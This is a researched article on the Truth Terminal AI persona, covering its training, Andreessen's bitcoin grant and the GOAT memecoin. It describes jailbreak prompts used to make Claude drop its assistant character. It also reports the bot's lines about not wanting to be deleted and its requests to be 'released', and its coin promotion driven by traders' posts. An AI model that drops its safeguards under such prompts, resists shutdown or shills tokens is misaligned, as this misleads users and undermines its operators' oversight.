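# Truth Terminal: the AI persona that received a bitcoin grant and a memecoin fortune

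## What was Truth Terminal, and where did it come from?

Truth Terminal is an AI persona that posts on X as @truth_terminal. Andy Ayrey, an artist and independent researcher from Wellington, New Zealand, built it and put it online in June 2024. In July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. In October an anonymous person turned one of its running jokes into a cryptocurrency, Goatseus Maximus (GOAT). The account endorsed the coin, and strangers sent it GOAT and similar tokens that were soon worth tens of millions of dollars on paper. Headlines called it the first AI millionaire. A language model wrote the posts, but Ayrey approved them before they went out, as Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* pointed out that month. The system is best described as semi-autonomous, meaning that the software writes its own text and a human decides what gets posted or carried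 out. Ayrey is its operator, the person who runs it, prompts it and can stop it.

Most of what we know about how Ayrey made Truth Terminal comes from interviews he gave after the bot became famous. In the BBC profile *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person*, Walker (2025) warns that many of the details are hard to confirm. The interviews are sometimes inconsistent, and the retellings are even more so.

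### How a language model writes

A large language model is a program that continues text. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) uses the example "Once upon a time". The model computes the probability that each word in its vocabulary comes next, and "there" gets a very high probability. The software then samples a word, which means picking one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A chatbot uses the same process on text laid out like a play script. The model supplies one character's lines and computes nothing between turns.

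Because the draw is random, the same text can lead to many different continuations, called branches. A person can generate several, keep one and continue from there. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* (Agnew), an interview for the Collective Intelligence Project, Ayrey describes working this way, selecting branches and following the more novel ones.

A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely words. The model gives each candidate word a score z, and the software makes that word's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If two words have probabilities of 90% and 10% when T is 1, they have 75% and 25% when T is 2, and about 99% and 1% when T is 0.5. Raising the temperature makes the text more surprising, but fairly soon it turns into nonsense.

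Accounts of Truth Terminal often confuse two ways of changing what a model writes, prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting means giving the model text to continue. It leaves the model unchanged, and its effect ends when the text is removed. Fine-tuning means training the model further on new examples, which changes its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In *14 items tagged “fine-tuning”*, the programmer Simon Willison passes on a comparison of prompted text to the notes in an open-notes exam, and advice that fine-tuning is better for teaching a style than for teaching facts. As an example of teaching a style, his page describes how Izzy Miller fine-tuned an early version of Llama, Meta's family of language models, on 500,000 messages from a group chat with college friends. The resulting model could continue the chat without them. Ayrey set out to make a similar model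 of himself.

### Wallets and memecoins

A cryptocurrency wallet consists of an address, which its owner can publish, and a private key, a secret number that authorises payments out. Anyone can send funds to the address without asking, and free tokens sent this way are called an airdrop. Spending the funds requires the private key, and holding that key is called custody. Calling a wallet "the bot's" therefore doesn't establish who can spend what is in it.

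Shanahan and Singler define a memecoin as a cryptocurrency associated with an internet meme, whose value depends largely on the hype its small investors generate. Anyone can make one anonymously on pump.fun, a site for launching coins on the Solana blockchain. Blockworks counted millions of memecoins on Solana and dismissed 99.9% of them as half-baked attempts to latch onto current events.

The usual measure of a coin's size is market capitalisation, the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens in existence. If a coin has a billion tokens and somebody buys one for 50 cents, its market capitalisation is $500 million, though only 50 cents has changed hands. The paper value of a person's holding can also be overstated, because it assumes that every token could be sold at the last price, and a big sale pushes the price down.

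### The Infinite Backrooms

Before Truth Terminal, Ayrey ran a digital consultancy called Constellate. According to Blockworks, he has described himself as "not a crypto person at all". He was interested in memetics, the theory that ideas copy themselves, mutate and compete somewhat as genes do. According to Pirate Wires, an online magazine that interviewed him at length, he reasoned that if most new ideas are recombinations of old ones, nothing should be better at producing them than a language model, provided that someone can get it to stop behaving as it was trained to. People in the field call this jailbreaking. People usually associate it with extracting drug recipes, but Ayrey wanted strange ideas.

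Anthropic released its Claude 3 models on 4 March 2024. Ayrey began talking to the largest of them, Claude 3 Opus, through the company's developer interface. He told Pirate Wires that he would open with a subject like sex, consciousness or disappearing into the void, then push gently for more, and that the replies got weirder as the conversation went on. The conversations also took up his evenings, so he automated them by having two instances of Opus talk to each other without a human taking part. On 19 March he announced a website for the transcripts, the Infinite Backrooms.

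Ayrey gave these two Claudes long, odd prompts that other copies of Claude had partly written. Some retellings wrongly say that he fine-tuned them on posts from the message board 4chan. Anthropic doesn't release Claude's weights, and Ayrey was using the model through the company's own interface.

The prompts shaped much of what the two instances wrote. Pirate Wires reports that one instance got a prompt about self-awareness and consciousness, while the other got a version of a jailbreak then going around, which made it simulate a computer. Shanahan and Singler used a prompt of apparently the same kind for one of their own conversations with Opus that March. They explain that instructions at the top tell the model it's in the mood to be a command line, the text-only screen where a user types orders to a computer. The user then types commands for an imaginary machine with godlike powers, and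 the model makes up the machine's output. They took the idea from WorldSim, a prompt by Karan Malhotra of the AI company Nous Research. After a few rounds, the model has dropped its polite-assistant character and will improvise myths and gods on request. Shanahan and Singler say most of the Backrooms transcripts resemble that conversation.

The Backrooms eventually held about 9,000 conversations. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that in roughly a third of them, the two models converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet culture, cites an X user who remarked on the recurring themes the day the Backrooms website opened. *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, a later Astral Codex Ten essay, suggests that Claude may have a slight bias toward talk of consciousness and bliss, too small to notice in an ordinary reply. When two copies talk, each output becomes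 the next input, so the bias compounds with each turn. If that's right, two models left alone will drift toward odd topics without anybody intending it, and the opening prompt has a lot of influence over which ones.

### The Goatse Gospel

One conversation moved away from Buddhism, or at least mixed it with other material, and produced a mock scripture about goatse, a sexually explicit shock image that internet pranksters have been tricking people into viewing since 1999. The text treats the image as a divine revelation and looking at it as a path to insight. Its names include the Gnosis of Goatse and the Goatse Gospel.

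Accounts differ on how spontaneous the religion was. In Pirate Wires, the two Claudes come up with it between themselves, and Ayrey finds it afterwards and is delighted to see "quite a sticky meme" come out of two AIs talking. Walker writes that Ayrey's goading helped the conversation along, but doesn't say whether that meant a suggestive opening prompt, a direct request or something in between. The goading deserves some weight because it counts against Ayrey's own story, in which the ideas arose between machines. Ayrey was also already familiar with goatse. Pirate Wires lists minion memes about it among the requests Claude had refused him in his own chats.

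Ayrey then wrote a paper about it, *When AIs Play God(se): The Emergent Heresies of LLMtheism*, a half-serious study of religions that language models generate, with the Goatse Gospel as its main case. The paper is dated 20 April 2024 and gives a made-up affiliation, the Department of Divine Shitposting at the University of Unbridled Speculation. Delphi Digital's *I have galloped into the infinite abyss upon a $GOAT* lists Claude 3 Opus as the paper's co-author. Delphi Digital and Blockworks both say that Ayrey published the paper, but All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, a reworded copy of a TechCrunch interview with him, says that it stayed unpublished. He probably put the file online and no journal printed it. The reworded interview also says that the paper went into the bot's training data.

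### Building the bot

Ayrey told Pirate Wires that he planned to build an AI clone of himself from his chats with Claude, so that the clone could keep talking to Claude forever. But he "fucked up the code", as he put it, and the script oversampled the moments when something he'd typed had made Claude refuse. Because a model learns most from the examples that appear most often in its training data, the clone copied Ayrey at his most provoking instead of the curious and reflective side he had wanted. The article calls this the edgelord teenage version of him, who had grown up on early-2000s web forums and trolled people in *World of Warcraft*.

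Nobody outside the project has checked the code to confirm Ayrey's account, and an accident makes a better story than a deliberate stunt. His account does fit two others, though all three come from him. He told Agnew the training material was "a sort of corruption" of his chats, and Walker describes it as transcripts of Ayrey trying to talk Opus into saying things it shouldn't.

In these chats, Ayrey had used Opus as a kind of diary. Walker mentions memes, past relationships and psychedelic experiences among the topics. All Global News adds business brainstorming, many jokes about backsides, journal entries about old traumas, and how he had helped friends through psychedelic trips.

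Other sources describe the training data differently. Blockworks says it was the Backrooms conversations, the paper and the darkest parts of the internet. Shanahan and Singler also trace it to the conversations between pairs of Claudes. Know Your Meme's *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000*, published the day after the gift, lists internet posts, memes and Ayrey's own writings. These accounts can overlap, and the data may well have included some Backrooms transcripts. But Lazar (2024), in *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire*, agrees with Ayrey's interviews that the core was Ayrey's own conversations with Claude. That fits the result best, because the bot sounds like Ayrey, as he noticed when he first switched it on.

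The amount of data is also unclear. Two figures are in circulation, about 500 conversations and 500 megabytes, and neither is reliable. The second comes from Ayrey, who told Agnew there was "maybe 500 megabytes"; the introduction to the same interview drops the "maybe". The two figures don't describe the same amount of text. Five hundred megabytes of plain English is roughly 80 million words, so 500 conversations would have to average around 160,000 words each, the length of a long novel. The longer of Shanahan and Singler's two sessions with Claude came to 43,000 words. Either the data included a lot besides those conversations, or someone put the wrong unit after the number 500.

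Ayrey trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on all this. Meta lets anyone download Llama, so Ayrey could alter it, which he couldn't do with Claude. Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal* describes the bot as running on Claude 3, which confuses the bot with the source of its training data. Lazar and Agnew both say Llama 70b and give no version number. Several retellings say Llama 3.1, but the bot can't have started on that version, because Meta released it in late July 2024, five weeks after the account's first post. Llama 3 is the most likely candidate, though the older Llama 2 also came in a 70-billion size. Llama 3 was available by 22 April, when Willison's *Replacing my best friends* gave instructions for running it. Ayrey may have moved the bot to 3.1 later, which would explain why accounts from the autumn name that version, but Lazar, Agnew and Walker don't mention a switch.

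Ayrey told Agnew that in one of his first conversations with the finished model, it produced lines about not wanting to be deleted and feeling sad when he turned it off. He says this gave him a bit of an existential crisis. The lines are less startling given that he had spent months drawing Claude out on consciousness and the void, and then trained the model to continue that sort of text. Shanahan and Singler suggest thinking of a language model in such moments as playing a character who discusses its own consciousness, and they see little evidence for taking the claims at face value. Ayrey found it funny as well as unsettling, and gave the character an X account.

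Walker, Blockworks and Know Your Meme all date Truth Terminal's first X post to 17 June 2024, and Know Your Meme quotes it as "hello I am online and ready to dispense truths". Pirate Wires puts both the building of the clone and the X account in July, which is too late. The bot reaches X through World Interface, a program of Ayrey's that, he told Walker, lets it operate its own computer, open applications, browse the web and talk to other AIs. The program carries out the commands in the model's text, except that posting needs Ayrey's input.

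### Why it kept talking about goatse

Goatse was already in the model before Ayrey put the bot into the Backrooms with the two Claudes, if his joke research paper was in its training data. Ayrey said as much in a post of 21 October 2024, which IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey* reproduces. He wrote that two AIs talking to each other had produced a "maladaptive meme virus", and that it had been "ensouled" into a language model by way of the paper. Know Your Meme says instead that the bot picked up its favourite subject after it entered the Backrooms. It did talk with the Claudes there, and went on about goatse so persistently that one of them told it off.

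Ayrey was involved at every step. He set up the conversations and, by Walker's account, goaded the models in the important one. He picked that conversation out of thousands of transcripts to write a paper about, then trained a model on the paper and on chats in which he had asked for goatse jokes himself. He supplied the training material, but because of the coding error he didn't choose its proportions, and he seems to have been surprised by the personality that resulted.

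Ayrey gives the base model more of the credit. He told Walker that his fine-tuning only gave access to the edgiest region of what Llama already contained, and that the bot's range goes far beyond anything he had discussed with Opus. He is partly right. Meta trained Llama on an enormous amount of internet text, which must have included plenty about a famous 25-year-old meme, and a few hundred megabytes of chat logs can't have taught the model all its jokes or its grammar. But other copies of Llama 70B were trained on the same internet text and didn't preach the Goatse Gospel, so the difference came from the data Ayrey added.

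Know Your Meme dates the account's first mention of goatse to 7 July, nearly three weeks after it began posting, though a model saturated with the subject might have mentioned it sooner. The delay may have been chance, since a model that is likely to raise a topic doesn't raise it in every branch. It may also have happened because Ayrey was deciding which branches the public saw. After the first mention, the set-up made further mentions more likely, because the model works from a feed of other people's posts and replies, the replies were now about goatse, and a language model continues the text it gets.

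## Why did Marc Andreessen send $50,000 in bitcoin?

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), was one of Truth Terminal's first few dozen followers on X, according to Pirate Wires. He sent it $50,000 about three weeks after its first post, apparently because he found the jokes funny, came to believe a machine was writing them, and already had a habit of giving money to people who do strange things with language models. Most of the evidence for these motives is his own account from October 2024, when GOAT had already made the grant famous and he had reason to choose his words carefully.

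### The exchange

On 8 July Ayrey posted about what Truth Terminal would do with $5 million. According to Know Your Meme, Andreessen reposted this with the comment "FREE @truth_terminal", and the bot replied by restating its $5 million plan. Later that day the bot told its followers that it and "marc" were talking about "buying me and releasing me". It wrote that it wanted respect and intended to make fart jokes, write poetry and contemplate "the goatse singularity".

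It isn't clear what releasing a language model would involve, since the model is a set of files that runs on whatever computer somebody pays for. DL News' *Marc Andreessen distances himself from obscene memecoin GOAT after $300m surge* quotes a more practical list of needs from another of the bot's posts: a "CPU to call my own", "AI tunings" (presumably more fine-tuning), "financial security", and a "token of appreciation" for "my creator". The last item was a payment to Ayrey, who approved the bot's posts.

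Andreessen offered a one-time grant of $50,000 in bitcoin, 1% of the sum in Ayrey's post. According to Pirate Wires, the bot answered that it was "OK with making money" as long as this fitted its core goals of fart jokes, poetry and the singularity. That's an odd reply to the offer of a gift, and it may be left over from the earlier talk of a purchase. Andreessen later said that he first thought of sending a term sheet, which sets out how much an investor will put in and what he wants in return. Then he remembered that he was dealing with a random bot that had no coherent business plan.

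The bot posted the address of a bitcoin wallet, which Ayrey confirmed that month he had made, and Andreessen sent the money. Know Your Meme reported the next day that the bot said it would use the money to pay for computing, upgrade its abilities, start a server on the chat platform Discord and hire some humans to help. People soon replied to the account asking for work. In answer to questions from Know Your Meme, the bot wrote that it would make Ayrey sing silly songs about goatse and then get him elected prime minister of New Zealand, which it considered more likely than not.

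The bot was also already talking about a coin. The same report mentions several posts about a possible token drop, media product or memecoin based on goatse, though it also quotes the bot demanding protection from "tokenisation". Later accounts get the order wrong, or at least make it too neat. Horowitz and Andreessen's *Truth Terminal – The AI Bot That Became a Crypto Millionaire* (2024), the firm's web page for a podcast about the affair, says that the funding sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token. *Terminal Of Truths* (2024), by the blockchain analysis company Arkham, also places the fixation on a token after the grant. But Know Your Meme published its report less than a day after the payment, so the bot had the idea before the money arrived or within hours of it. Talking to a famous investor may well have prompted the idea, but the $50,000 itself can't have had much to do with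 it.

### The date and the amount

The best-supported date for the payment is 9 July, US time. Know Your Meme's report, posted at 2:16 pm US Eastern time on 10 July, says the grant was made "last evening", and Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) also gives 9 July. There is some basis for 8 July, when the conversation started in US time, and for 10 July, which was already the date in New Zealand, 16 hours ahead of New York, when the payment was made. Pirate Wires places the negotiations within the account's first week, which is too early. If the account's first post went out on 17 June, the money arrived 22 days later.

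Bitcoin traded at around $58,000 on 9 July, so $50,000 would have been roughly 0.86 of a bitcoin. Arkham, which traces such payments, gives only the dollar figure and doesn't identify the transaction. Protos says "approximately $50,000", which is probably precise enough here. Anyone with the address from the thread can look up the exact amount and time of the payment on bitcoin's public ledger, but the ledger doesn't record why somebody sent it.

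### What kind of grant it was

On 15 October 2024, the day GOAT became a big story, Andreessen wrote that he had sent a "personal $50K no-string-attached unconditional research grant" to the bot and to Ayrey, DL News reports. He was responding to a post by AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, an X account that publishes alarmed commentary about AI. The post said that he had sent the bitcoin to help an AI agent "escape into the wild", and that the agent had now "spawned" a cryptocurrency worth $150 million. Many readers took this to mean that the bot had made the coin. Andreessen also wrote that he had nothing to do with GOAT and owned none of it.

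"Personal" means the money was his own, not the firm's. "Unconditional" means he got no shares, no promise of repayment and no say in what happened next, so the payment was effectively a gift. Unlike an investor in Ayrey's project, Andreessen had no claim on anything when the bot's wallet filled up with memecoins three months later.

The statement was convenient for him, but it is partly supported by what people wrote in July. Know Your Meme used the word "grant" the day after the payment. "Research" is less well supported. According to the July report, the money was for the bot to pursue its projects and remain independent, and apart from the tunings, a funding body would recognise little on the bot's list as research. But because the grant had no conditions, the label describes what Andreessen hoped for and didn't oblige Ayrey to do anything.

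Several retellings give the donation a purpose that Andreessen didn't mention in his statement. *Truth Terminal: A reconstruction of events* (2024), a LessWrong forum post, says he donated the money so that the AI could promote its religion. In a July headline, Know Your Meme said he was paying for the launch of a goatse memecoin. Both purposes come from the bot's posts about its own plans for the money. The escape story presumably grew out of the joke "FREE @truth_terminal".

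Andreessen gave more detail on a podcast with his co-founder Ben Horowitz, which a16z released on 22 October. Coinlive (2024), a cryptocurrency news site, has a long text of the conversation. The text is an English version of a Chinese translation and calls Ayrey "Andy Amy" and Claude "Cloud", so it's useful for the gist of what Andreessen said but not for his exact words. He began by saying that the firm hadn't created GOAT, didn't endorse it and had no financial interest in it, that the coin had no underlying value, and that listeners should never look up goatse.

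Andreessen did acknowledge that the grant had contributed to the coin's emergence. That seems right, and it doesn't contradict his denial, because he could contribute without planning the coin or owning any of it. The Information, a technology news outlet, reports that his posts drew attention to Truth Terminal before somebody made GOAT in its honour. The public gift from a billionaire was much of the reason the bot seemed worth honouring with a coin.

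A second Chinese compilation of the podcast, ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT* (2024), has a subtitle about how "the AI we funded" turned $50,000 into millions. This misdescribes the grant, because Andreessen paid as an individual and the memecoin fortune came from tokens that strangers sent to another wallet, not from the $50,000.

### A habit of giving grants

Andreessen said on the podcast that a16z had run a programme of small research grants for a while. He had also made many no-strings grants directly, he said, and this payment was one of them. He wanted to let people follow their ideas and see how far they got. Besides Ayrey, he named Pliny, a pseudonymous experimenter who jailbreaks nearly every new model soon after its release, and Janus, another pseudonymous experimenter.

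Andreessen also explained why he likes this sort of work. He compared the big companies' chatbots to a nagging fourth-grade teacher crossed with the world's worst HR manager, and partly blamed the AI safety movement. Truth Terminal's persona was rude, funny and hard to embarrass. The bot was also built on Meta's Llama, and Andreessen pointed out that he sits on Meta's board. For someone with his views, it was a cheap and very visible demonstration of what a less restricted model could be like.

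His firm also had a commercial interest in the story, because a16z invests heavily in cryptocurrency. Andreessen called the bot probably the first example of AI and crypto coming together. Horowitz argued that existing payment systems are built for a human at both ends, so machines that pay each other will need something like cryptocurrency. That interest explains why both men were glad to tell the story in October. It explains the July payment less well, because the account was then only a few weeks old and GOAT, which later reached $300 million, didn't exist yet.

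a16z itself gave Ayrey a grant almost a year later. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) announced the third batch of recipients of the firm's Open Source AI Grants on 26 June 2025. It describes the programme as "grant funding (not an investment)" for hackers, researchers and small teams who support AI development outside the major labs. The eight recipients include Pliny, Janus and "Andy Ayrey (@truth_terminal)", who was chosen for exploring AI autonomy and cultural influence through semi-autonomous agents. The announcement gives no amounts or conditions.

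The 2024 grant came from Andreessen himself and the 2025 grant from his firm. People could easily confuse the two, especially as he switched between "we" and "I" when he talked about grants on the podcast. The 2025 grant makes his account of the 2024 one more believable, because the firm funded the same kind of work by the same group of people, again without taking a share. The 2025 grant list also describes the system more carefully. The podcast page had called Truth Terminal "autonomous" and credited it with producing its posts independently. The list calls it "semi-autonomous" and names the human as the recipient, although the text above the list still counts truth_terminal among the "researchers".

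### Did Andreessen think he was paying a bot?

Andreessen said on the podcast that he had privately checked whether the bot was authentic. He suspected at first that it was a joke and that a human was writing the lines, so he exchanged messages with Ayrey, who sent him many chat logs. Andreessen concluded that either Ayrey was the funniest person in the world with a lot of free time, or the model really was amazing, and he decided on the second explanation.

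Protos disputes this, saying that Andreessen knew "of course" that he was donating to Ayrey and not to an AI agent, and that both men humorously played up a perfect storyline for social media. The article treats this as obvious and cites no document, interview or message to support it.

The money more or less obviously went to Ayrey, and Andreessen agrees. His October statement names Ayrey as a recipient alongside the bot, and he said on the podcast that he was effectively giving the money to Ayrey. A program can't legally own property, and Andreessen, as a venture capitalist, would have known that. Ayrey didn't hide his role. Know Your Meme reported the day after the payment that he acknowledged prompting the model and then posting what it wrote.

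Andreessen could have checked privately that a model had written the jokes, sent the money knowing that it would end up with Ayrey, and still talked to the bot in public as though it were a prisoner awaiting release. The evidence supports little more than The Information's description, which is that he chatted with the bot, joked with it and flattered it, then gave it bitcoin "in an apparent bid to help fund Ayrey's project".

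Protos is also right that Andreessen played along. He was still doing so in October, when he described how the bot had negotiated with Ayrey and paid him $1,000 for the ability to make images. But playing along doesn't mean he helped arrange the joke. Protos doesn't say whether it means that Andreessen and Ayrey agreed on the grant before the first post on 8 July and staged the negotiation, or that Andreessen decided during the thread, which would make it a real exchange with a silly premise.

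Andreessen's checking also had limits, since the logs came from Ayrey. Their volume is decent evidence that a machine wrote the text, because few people would write that many jokes by hand to fool one investor, but it's poor evidence that the machine acted alone. A person who picked the best of many outputs would have just as many logs. Andreessen also had some odd ideas about the system. He told listeners that Ayrey had trained it on the complete works of the philosopher Nick Land, along with Baudrillard and McLuhan, but Ayrey mentions none of them in his account to Pirate Wires.

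The timing is also off. In Coinlive's text, Andreessen says he had been messaging Ayrey for months, and he says this before describing the grant, but the account was 22 days old when he paid. Either he sent the money while still unsure and did much of the checking afterwards, or he remembered weeks as months. I lean towards bad memory, if only because he also said the account had been active for eight or nine months, when it had been active for four.

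The private messages between Andreessen and Ayrey would settle most of this if they were dated. They would show what Andreessen asked before 9 July, what Ayrey told him about his own part in the posts, and whether anybody mentioned $50,000 before it came up in the thread. The model's logs for 8 and 9 July would also help, because they would include the replies to Andreessen that Ayrey decided not to post. The public ledger can't show whether Ayrey had the wallet ready before Andreessen typed "FREE", because a bitcoin address doesn't appear there until somebody pays into it.

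## How did the GOAT token begin, and how did the bot come to hold it?

An anonymous person made GOAT on 10 October 2024, about an hour after Truth Terminal posted the name "Goatseus Maximus", and other strangers then gave the bot nearly two million of the coins. The bot didn't make the coin, and Ayrey says he didn't either. The bot's holdings were gifts, not returns on Andreessen's $50,000 in bitcoin, although the popular version says it launched a cryptocurrency and turned that money into a fortune. It's much harder to say how far the bot's posts were responsible for the price.

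### The afternoon of 10 October

X encodes the time of each post in the post's ID number, so the main events can be dated to the minute. The times below are in UTC, which was four hours ahead of New York and thirteen behind Wellington.

At 20:11 the bot posted about a species it had made up. Know Your Meme's *Goatseus Maximus (GOAT)* quotes the line as "I think I'm going to call them Goatseus Maximus", a pun on gluteus maximus, the buttock muscle. In another post that day, the bot promised to keep writing about Goatseus Maximus "until I manifest it into existence". At 21:17 an X user called chev pointed the bot to a new coin of that name. According to CoinDesk's *Crypto Degens Baited an Experimental AI Bot Into Promoting a Memecoin* (2024), several users replied with the coin's contract address, which identifies it on the blockchain, and the words "Manifestation complete".

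At 23:16 Ayrey asked the bot on X whether it endorsed the coin and whether it would buy any. At 23:28 the bot posted "I endorse the $GOAT token on Solana", called it a funny meme that had people excited, and added "you own your memes, your memes don't own you".

It was then early evening in New York and just after noon on 11 October in Wellington. Some accounts date the endorsement to the 11th because it was already past midnight in London.

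### How pump.fun works

CoinDesk reports that whoever made GOAT paid less than $2 to do it. On pump.fun, a user chooses a name and a picture, and the site's software creates a billion tokens and starts selling them. The creator doesn't need to find a first buyer or put up any money for people to trade against.

*Predicting the success of new crypto-tokens* (Marino, Naviglio and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software sets the price. It offers about 793 million of the tokens for sale and reserves the other 207 million. It prices them as though it had a pool of x units of SOL, Solana's own currency, and y tokens. The price of one token is x/y, and x times y stays constant. Each purchase adds SOL to the pool and removes tokens, which raises the price. The pool starts with 30 imaginary SOL and 1.073 billion tokens, of which about 280 million are also imaginary. Once buyers have paid in 85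 real SOL, x has reached 115 and the price has risen by a factor of (115/30)², or nearly 15. The coin then "graduates", meaning that the software moves the buyers' SOL and the reserved tokens to an ordinary exchange, where supply and demand set the price.

These figures describe the site in September 2025, but GOAT's launch fits them. At the opening price, a billion tokens are worth 28 SOL, or about $4,000 in October 2024. Squiffs reported the same launch value in *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts its Own Memecoin*, an article for the crypto news site The Defiant.

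Early buyers have a large advantage. The first person to spend one SOL gets about 34 million tokens, or 3.4% of the total supply, while the same SOL spent at graduation buys about 2.4 million. The creator gets no free share, according to *The Memecoin Phenomenon* (Mancino, 2025), but can still be the first buyer. Marino and colleagues found that creators systematically pump and dump, pushing up the price and then selling to the people who bought after them. So people can make money by watching a popular account for a phrase that would make a good coin and acting quickly.

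In July, Truth Terminal pitched Andreessen a token that only people who had engaged enough with its account could buy. Squiffs writes that users then started "farming" interactions with the bot. The farming had tailed off by October, but Blockworks says that hundreds of people had been pitching their own tokens to the bot for months.

### Who made the coin

Know Your Meme gives the creator's pump.fun name as EZX7c1, which doesn't identify anybody. According to the crypto news site ForkLog, the wallet that created GOAT also launched a coin called Gospodin, named after a fictional pet of Truth Terminal's. The creator seems to have followed the bot closely and turned its jokes into coins to see which would sell.

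Ayrey denied that he or the bot had made GOAT. On 13 October he wrote that someone else had made it and tagged the bot, which then endorsed it. He had reason to deny it, since launching a coin and having his own bot promote it would have looked bad. But the denial fits the other known facts, and nobody has linked the creator's wallet to him.

Lazar accepts that an unknown person made the coin, but remarks that Ayrey had signalled in August that he intended to do something like it. Lazar gives no details or quotation. The most likely basis for the remark is a 5 August post on the bot's account about plans to launch a token called TRUTH. The bot wrote that post and Ayrey approved it, but the token had a different name and the plan was apparently never carried out. The post shows that Ayrey was willing to let the bot talk about launching a token two months before GOAT, but not that he launched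 GOAT himself. If he was preparing an official token, he would have had some reason not to launch a rival to it anonymously.

Ayrey did, however, approve the post about manifesting Goatseus Maximus into existence. The bot's audience had been pestering it about coins since July, so the post was close to an invitation to create one, whether or not he saw it that way.

### Did Ayrey prompt the endorsement?

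Ayrey publicly asked the bot for its view of the coin twelve minutes before the endorsement, and the bot's "I endorse" reads like an answer. This is hard to reconcile with The Information's statement that the bot hyped the coin "unprompted" by Ayrey, or with Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*, which calls the endorsement an "apparently independent choice".

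The Information's claim is better supported if it is about the bot's enthusiasm in general. CoinDesk reproduces another post, in which the bot calls Goatseus Maximus "a great meme that i am happy to see take off" and asks for more meme projects. CoinDesk dates that post to 10 October and the endorsement to 11 October, so the praise seems to have come before the endorsement, and probably before Ayrey asked anything.

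Even then, traders were prompting the bot. GOAT holders kept tagging the account, and their posts went into the feed that the model reads before it writes. The posts almost certainly worked as prompts, without any retraining, although CoinDesk says the bot took them into its training data. Ayrey described the result in a post that Squiffs quotes: "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling". He meant that every continuation the model was offering him promoted a coin (shilling is promoting something for gain). He added that he would have to rethink how the bot handled mentions.

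According to The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token*, Ayrey later said that the bot "writes all of its own tweets" and that he doesn't "inject messaging into its prompting". This can be true if he meant, as he probably did, that he hadn't added an instruction to promote GOAT. But a language model continues whatever text it is given, including its operator's questions. Ayrey may have had a good reason to ask, such as wanting a clear statement on record before people spent more money, but he put a yes-or-no question to a model whose feed was full of people praising the coin, and he let it post its answer of yes.

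### Why strangers gave it coins

The gifts started soon after the endorsement. According to Lazar, an X user invited the bot to give a Solana address so that people could send it GOAT, and the bot replied with one. Unchained, a crypto news outlet, says the bot shared the address on 12 October. The Solana wallet was new and separate from the bitcoin wallet that had received Andreessen's money. DL News says Ayrey appears to have created the Solana wallet.

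The wallet received about 1.93 million GOAT, or 0.19% of the supply, by Lazar's count. Ayrey reported holding another 1.25 million. Together that's about 0.3% of the supply, which matches the figure Blockworks took from the public ledger. Blockworks says all of it was gifted. Ayrey said he had not traded the coin.

Giving tokens to a chatbot makes sense as advertising. Suppose you hold ten million GOAT and send the bot 1% of them. If the gift gets the bot to mention the coin and the price rises by a little over 1%, your remaining tokens are worth as much as all ten million were before. The gift can advertise the coin even if the bot never posts about it. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* compares the wallet to a billboard, because anyone who looks it up on the blockchain sees the name of every coin in it. The gifts were also cheap. At a market capitalisation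 of $19 million, the level Squiffs reports from GOAT's first rally, 1.93 million tokens were worth about $37,000 on paper. Donors also helped make the first AI millionaire, which was a good story for anyone who owned the coin.

Others copied the idea, and by late October the wallet held more than 300 kinds of token, most of them with no real value. The most elaborate gift was SCOOP, which began when fans searched the Backrooms transcripts and found a passage in which a character called Tim plans a coin and wants half the supply for himself. Somebody launched the coin and sent half the supply to the bot. Pirate Wires reports that scammers and fans made thousands of coins in the bot's honour and tweeted at it nonstop. It also reports that the bot once posted about a token because an account had threatened to throw the bot in a bathtub with a microwave.

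Wallets can't block airdrops, so donors could send the bot tokens without its consent. The wallet's contents therefore reflect what donors hoped to promote rather than what the bot or Ayrey was trying to acquire.

### How far did the bot's posts move prices?

It's hard to infer much from GOAT's rise, though most people start there. CoinDesk reports that the coin had a market capitalisation of just over $1.8 million before the bot started posting about it on 11 October, by which it presumably means the endorsement. By 16 October it stood at $300 million, a rise of about 16,000%. But the coin had already grown about 450-fold before the endorsement, from $4,000 to $1.8 million in little more than two hours. That early growth didn't depend on the endorsement, though it owed something to the bot, because the coin's name came from the bot and so, it seems, did some early praise.

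The endorsement didn't reach that many people. It had just over 240 likes after 13 days, according to Know Your Meme. What seems to be the same post had about 60,200 views after six days. By comparison, a trader's 16 October post complaining that nobody had told him about GOAT got 1,300 likes in a week. The crowd that pushed the coin's value into the hundreds of millions mostly arrived later, and many were drawn by a story about the bot.

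DL News reports that GOAT doubled on 15 October after the AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes post about Andreessen's bitcoin. People who had apparently misread the post told each other that a chatbot had created its own cryptocurrency. The bot didn't write the post, and a good part of the post's appeal was Andreessen's name. CoinDesk says traders were calling GOAT the first "VC-backed, AI-endorsed" token, although no venture capitalist had backed it. Shanahan and Singler likewise give much of the credit to the memecoin community, which adopted and hyped the coin and its lore.

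Kelly Ye, a portfolio manager who told Unchained that she had financial exposure to GOAT, credited the bot more directly. She argued that a language model that can keep promoting a coin replaces paid influencers, and cited growth from 4,000 to 40,000 holders. But Andreessen or the rising price could also have attracted those holders.

#### The RUSSELL episode

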